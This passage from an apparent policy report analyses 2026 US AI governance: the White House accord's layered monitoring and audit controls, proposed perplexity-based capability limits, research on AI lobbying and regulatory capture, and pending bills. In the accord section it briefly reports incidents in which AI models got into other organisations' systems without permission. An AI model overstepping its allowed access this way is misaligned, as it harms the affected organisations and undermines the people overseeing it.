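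| Request on GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI: open release | Limited release until July | OpenAI, by consent | Aimed at one company | Stronger in practice |
| Framework, August | Positions not public | Unpublished review | Companies that take part | Open-weight developers apparently outside | Impossible to classify |

The framework may be strong, but without its text, outsiders cannot check what a model must do to pass, which companies the framework covers, or whether officials apply it evenly.

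### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

1. The company monitors each model's abilities and behaviour in training and in use, and makes sure that it does not break into other systems.
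2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, so the two men apparently wanted different things to follow (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). A few days later, AFP reported that a new White House task force would have 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities, and that its job included preventing "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle,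 *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

The timing suggests that accidents mattered more than lobbying. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents during tests. Those incidents gave the White House a reason to demand something and the companies a reason to offer it.

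On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, and the new deadlines do not change that.

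The accord is voluntary, so it has no force as a safety rule. A company that misses a deadline faces no fine, and it chooses its own auditor. The accord places no burden on small developers, or on Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell their own models. If Congress later wrote the four layers into law, the advantage to large companies could be considerable, because an audit and an independent board committee cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A revenue threshold like California's would remove most of that advantage.

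The accord requires one auditor and does not specify what the auditor may see. Anthropic had already offered more. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, announced that the company would bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents.

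### Limits on how capable models may become

In November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on the product itself. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits based on a shared measure called perplexity (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes "relative to people". Under the plan, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

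Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts two words in turn and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by that mean, so here it is 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a floor that a company would promise not to go below until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

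Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, and agreed that AI systems should not improve themselves without human oversight. But he saw three problems with using perplexity as a limit.

Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for success. Two models with a perplexity of 4 could differ greatly in what they can do if one has had ten times as much of this practice.

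The measure is also easy to game. A company could choose training data that made its model slightly worse at predicting the test text but no worse at programming. Finally, a limit on the first stage would push companies to put more effort into the second, which the limit does not cover.

All three objections concern the measure, and Kaplan supports pacing in principle. Amodei had called for pacing before OpenAI did. Both companies are asking for limits that would apply to themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that large AI firms always want weaker rules. But a proposal doesn't restrict them until someone adopts it, and a company that wants to spend less on an expensive race has a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

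Who would gain depends on details that neither company has settled. Suppose the floor is 4, the leading company's model is at 4.2 and a smaller rival's is at 6. The leader must soon stop, while the rival can keep improving until it has nearly caught up. But if the safeguards needed to go below 4 cost $1 billion, the leader can probably pay and the rival probably cannot, so the rival would have to stop at 4 while the leader continued. A company that never joins, in China or elsewhere, would be free to pass them both.

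## Whether the pattern in other industries holds for AI

Some researchers have looked for AI companies' influence directly, in news reports, interviews and letters to regulators. Their studies cover far more activity than a comparison of a few bills, but they mostly measure companies' attempts to influence rules rather than the effects of those attempts.

### What studies of AI lobbying have counted

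*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms through which companies can capture AI regulation. Some are familiar, such as lobbying, private meetings with officials and hiring people who have just left government. Others are much broader, such as exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its harms. Birhane and colleagues looked for all 27 in 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

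Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection of 100 that experts had deliberately built around capture in a private online forum. The other 75 came from a Google News search for coverage of AI policy around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. From the 24,629 results, the researchers kept only Reuters articles, narrowed them by title to 181, and sampled 75.

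Two researchers read each article separately, marked every mechanism they saw and copied out the passage that showed it. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms in 44 and none of the same mechanisms in 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any mechanism that one of them still thought unsupported. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but the two agreed so little at first that another pair of readers might have reached quite different totals.

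The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the forum but only 3 per cent of those from Reuters.

A count like this cannot show that companies changed any rules, because it has no comparison group. If reporters mention lobbying in 40 of 100 articles about AI bills that legislators later weakened, and also in 40 of 100 articles about bills that passed intact, then lobbying has no visible connection with the result. Birhane and colleagues did not compare rules that changed with rules that did not, and they acknowledge that their results do not measure effects on regulation.

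The arguments in the articles are better evidence of what companies want. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Nearly all the recurring arguments were for fewer, later or looser rules. This fits better with the view that large firms weaken rules than with the view that they seek rules their rivals cannot afford. However, the researchers were looking for arguments that justified capture, and they might not have counted a company's request for licences as one.

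Earlier interviews support the same conclusion. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They discussed companies using rules against competitors in only three interviews.

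One of those three thought that because AI companies were not yet making money from their products, they were not yet trying to keep rivals out. That reason is out of date. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which is still a fair point about the most advanced models. A former congressional staffer suggested a different motive, which is that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that competitors must spend as much. SB 53 fits this quite well, since the leading developers had published safety plans before it passed.

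Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. But they spoke before California or New York passed its law, so their answer is weak evidence about the situation now. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest, so people who disagree about the goals will often disagree about whether a policy has been captured.

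In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the capture argument, the claim that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations about AI and extracted the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

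Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. This is good evidence about formal comments, but a company can influence an agency in other ways. For instance, it may describe unpublished data about its own models in a private meeting without citing anything.

### Competing accusations of capture

People who think AI companies have too much influence disagree about what the companies use it for.

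Birhane and colleagues believe that companies and governments are weakening protection together, and want policymakers to treat this as an emergency. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, analyse how governments and companies compete over AI rules. In a summary for ProMarket, they describe President Trump's order of January 2025, which rescinded several Biden-era safety measures, as a decisive move towards the industry's interests. The best support for this view is that the companies have mostly asked legislators for narrower, later or weaker rules.

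An essay from the R Street Institute makes the opposite accusation, using Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. It casts sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers, who want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Competition gives the large developers a strong motive. According to the essay, five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

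An opinion article in the Washington Examiner makes the same charge against Anthropic because it endorsed liability and disclosure laws, and bans on exporting AI chips. The article quotes Sacks, Trump's adviser, who called this a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

Developers of open-weight models have a further objection, whatever their size. A company that runs a model on its own computers can obey an order to withdraw it, but one that has published the weights cannot. Exempting small developers would not help a large company that publishes its weights. But because nobody can recall such a model, there is also more reason to be careful before releasing it.

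Safety advocates answer that a law aimed only at the largest developers burdens them most, so it would be a poor way to crush small ones. A LessWrong forum post, *reverse regulatory capture*, adds that companies sometimes complain of capture to defeat a rule they dislike. Meta's behaviour is consistent with this. Its chief AI scientist accused rivals of attempting capture in 2023, and the company opposed SB 1047 the following year. He may well have been sincere, but a competitor's accusation of capture is no better as evidence than the accused company's request for regulation.

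So far, the exclusion argument fits the state laws badly, because their revenue thresholds exempt start-ups from the heaviest duties. It fits chip export bans better, because a foreign developer that cannot buy the best chips will find it harder to train a large model, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting the bans.

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, expects the AI industry's influence to grow over time. Policymakers often learn about a technology's harms only as people use it, and meanwhile the industry gains money, employees and political allies. By the time legislators know what to require, the industry may be strong enough to stop them. Callander also predicts that the first companies will lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach, which will push later companies to copy it.

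The computing thresholds in AI laws have had nearly the opposite effect. If a leading company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a newcomer matches it with a tenth as many, only the leading company's model comes under California's law. That rewards a new approach but leaves an equally capable model outside the law.

### Who builds the most dangerous products, and who gets hurt

In vaping and hemp, the products that most worried regulators often came from newcomers or unlicensed sellers. An established firm could call for action against them with little risk to itself. In AI, the leading companies build the most capable models, which are the ones legislators fear most. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies whose models are advanced enough to fall under a planned federal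 bill.

A rule that targets the greatest danger will therefore bind the companies with the most political influence. Supervision will be easier, since a regulator can watch three companies more closely than three hundred. But those companies will have more reason to resist the rule than Altria has to resist the seizure of illegal vapes.

The closest parallel is cigarettes, where the best-selling product was harmful. The 2009 act softened the effect on Philip Morris by exempting cigarettes already on sale. A similar exemption would help an AI company much less, because it replaces its models far more often than Philip Morris replaces Marlboro.

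Companies other than the leaders may also build dangerous models. If R Street is right that ten developers are close behind, a law that named today's largest companies would soon miss some equally dangerous models. A threshold based on what a model can do would adapt better, but someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law covered it.

AI also differs in who suffers the harm. A smoker or a gambler mostly harms himself and his family. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, and most of them have never bought anything from the model's developer. Klein and Leffler's argument works less well here, because it relies on customers leaving a seller that has let them down. The developer would probably get bad publicity, but its other customers might still be happy with the product.

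This is a problem for R Street's essay, which proposes private governance instead of government rules. Insurers and competing standard-setting bodies would write rules for developers, and a body whose rules failed to keep users safe would lose business. That might protect users, but it may not protect the hospital's patients, who do not choose which standard the developer follows.

An insurer has a better reason to care about the patients, since it may have to pay their claims, but it pays only up to the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion, a disaster costing $100 billion is no worse for the insurer than one costing $1 billion. The developer may not have enough assets to cover the rest, as in Shavell's example of the nuclear plant. Unlike nuclear utilities, AI companies do not have to share the cost of one another's accidents.

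The case for binding rules is therefore stronger in AI than in betting or vaping, but that does not make the rules more likely to pass. People who might be harmed by a future attack do not know that they will be, so by Olson's reasoning they will organise even less readily than smokers or gamblers. A large attack with identifiable victims could change that quickly.

### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

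The FDA required an application for nearly every e-cigarette, even those from small companies. But the state AI laws place most of their duties on large companies, which can reverse the advantage that safety rules usually give them.

Suppose a law costs each company it covers $10 million a year and exempts those with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
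|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| $100 million | 10% | None |

Without the exemption, the law would favour the largest of the three companies, but with it the smallest has the advantage and the one just above the threshold is worst off. Small developers could still face costs indirectly, for example if business customers refused to buy from a supplier without an audit.

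A law can also lose its effect if customers or developers go elsewhere. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game in which a government decides whether to regulate and a company decides whether to obey or evade the rule. The government then decides whether to enforce the rule more strictly, and the company can respond by leaving the country.

An example with invented numbers shows how enforcement affects whether companies obey a rule, evade it or leave the country. Obeying the rule costs a company $50 million a year. Evading it carries a 20 per cent chance of a $150 million fine, an expected cost of $30 million, so the company evades. If the government hires more investigators and the chance of a fine rises to 50 per cent, the expected cost of evading becomes $75 million. A company earning $500 million in that country will then obey, but one earning only $40 million will leave,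 because obeying and evading both cost more than it earns.

Lancieri and colleagues give examples of companies avoiding strict rules. Google and Meta left China rather than comply with censorship, and Meta and Apple delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. They expect countries to regulate AI differently, with some cooperation between allies. Their framework explains why a government might weaken its rules to keep a company, but not how often this happens. A threat to leave is easy to make, so legislators should judge it by how much the company earns in their country.

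Open-weight models complicate the game, because people can go on running their copies after the developer has left the country.

Open models have a smaller share of the market than their quality might suggest. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in quality. Brookings attributes the gap to the cost of switching once a customer has built software around a closed model. Convenience and support may also explain part of it.

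A rule that covered only closed models would protect against some kinds of harm better than others. It would reach most people who might get bad advice from a chatbot, because most people use closed models. But a criminal who wanted to attack a bank could choose a model outside the rule. In sports betting, too, the people who most need a limit have the strongest reason to avoid it, but they have to find another bookmaker each time they want to bet, whereas the criminal needs to download a suitable model only once.

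### Governments that buy what they regulate

States have a reason to be lenient with tobacco companies because they want to keep collecting cigarette taxes. Governments have different reasons to be lenient with AI companies. They use the companies' products and want the companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Birhane and colleagues describe governments as deeply dependent on the largest technology companies for computing infrastructure. An official whose department relies on a model may hesitate to order it off the market.

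Buying also gives a government power over the seller. It can write stricter safety terms into a contract than legislators could pass as law, although those terms cover only the government's own use. It can also press for looser terms, as the Pentagon did when it asked Anthropic to relax its limits on military uses. By contrast, a government that regulates casinos normally needs only tax revenue from them.

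Officials are also likely targets of some AI attacks, which may affect what they regulate first. The federal early-access order of June 2026 focuses on hacking. Stan reports that Senator Ted Cruz said the talks on the planned Senate bill were about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. A government protecting itself will care about hacking and catastrophic threats, but it has less direct interest in preventing chatbots from harming teenagers.

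Regulators and companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees predicted that companies would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide for California on how to implement SB 53, lists where its contributors went afterwards. One is now at Anthropic, another is at the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that the guide favours the companies, but a state that wants independent advice may have trouble finding experts who neither work for a developer nor expect to.

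### What sports betting would predict

Nearly every state that legalised online betting required age checks and self-exclusion, but none made deposit limits compulsory. If AI follows the same pattern, the law will probably require reporting, documentation and audits before it sets binding limits on training or release. A safety report costs a company about the same however much its model earns, but delaying a release costs more as sales rise.

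US law has mostly developed in that order.

| Rule | Main cost to a leading developer | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Staff time | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
| Outside audits | Fees, and letting outsiders see internal systems | California sets standards for auditors; a House draft would require audits |
| Power to block a release | Sales while the block lasts | In a Senate draft; officials have used export controls instead |
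| Limits on training | Sales from more capable models | Proposals from companies, but no law |

The first row comes from *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, which found that all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Rules on audits have come more slowly. Legislators removed audits from SB 53, but in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and the other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out certain audits.

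The registry partly regulates the market for auditors, rather than developers. If few firms qualify, audits could become expensive, which would matter most to small companies that need an audit to comply with another state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California would create its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

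The predicted order, in which governments require only reporting before they impose costlier duties, has important exceptions in AI. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although Congress had passed no law requiring developers to report incidents or undergo audits. The European Union used a single act to require providers of the largest models both to document those models and to reduce the dangers those models pose.

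Some AI companies have also asked for stricter rules than the betting comparison would suggest. Xinhua reports that OpenAI urged Congress in September to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since supported limits on the pace of development. Sportsbooks did not campaign for compulsory deposit limits on their own customers. If legislators adopted strict limits on the pace of AI development and the companies continued to support them, the comparison would be seriously flawed.

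Even where the order matches, industry resistance may not be the reason. Legislators may begin with reporting because they don't yet know what to limit. Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose their practices and letting the government check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's report likewise argues that transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

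The two explanations predict different responses to new evidence. If legislators only lacked information, repeated reports of the same kind of failure should lead them to restrict whatever causes it. If companies were blocking the costly rules, the reports should accumulate without new limits. Callander's race also predicts that limits will become harder to pass as the industry grows, even as the evidence for them improves.

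### Decisions that would count against the prediction

Most of the laws in the table predate this report's comparison with betting, so matching them is a weak test of it. Legislators' future decisions will be a better test.

The Senate bill may be the most important of these. According to Stan, it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, though companies could challenge such a decision in court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. If Congress passed the bill with a usable power to block releases and did not first require audits, the prediction would be wrong about model releases, which are among the most valuable things an AI company does.

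The bill would also override state AI laws. If negotiators kept that provision but removed the power to block releases, the outcome would be much more like that in sports betting, and people could have less protection than some states already give them.

A House draft from June fits the prediction better. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If an audit revealed a new danger in the first year, states could not respond with their own limits on AI development until the fourth.

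California could also disprove the prediction by amending SB 53 to forbid releases that fail a safety test, as the original RAISE Act would have done in New York. The state must still decide how detailed safety plans need to be, as Singer and colleagues point out, and that smaller choice could matter too. If officials accept a few pages of general promises, SB 53 will remain a reporting law and give the public little information. But it could start to delay releases if they demand specific tests and enforce the results.

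Extending the audits to developers below the revenue threshold would support the argument that large companies want to exclude small ones only if the largest companies asked for the change and there was no evidence that the smaller developers' models were dangerous. Lowering the threshold because a small company had built a dangerous model would not support it, since the extra burden would then be a response to risk.
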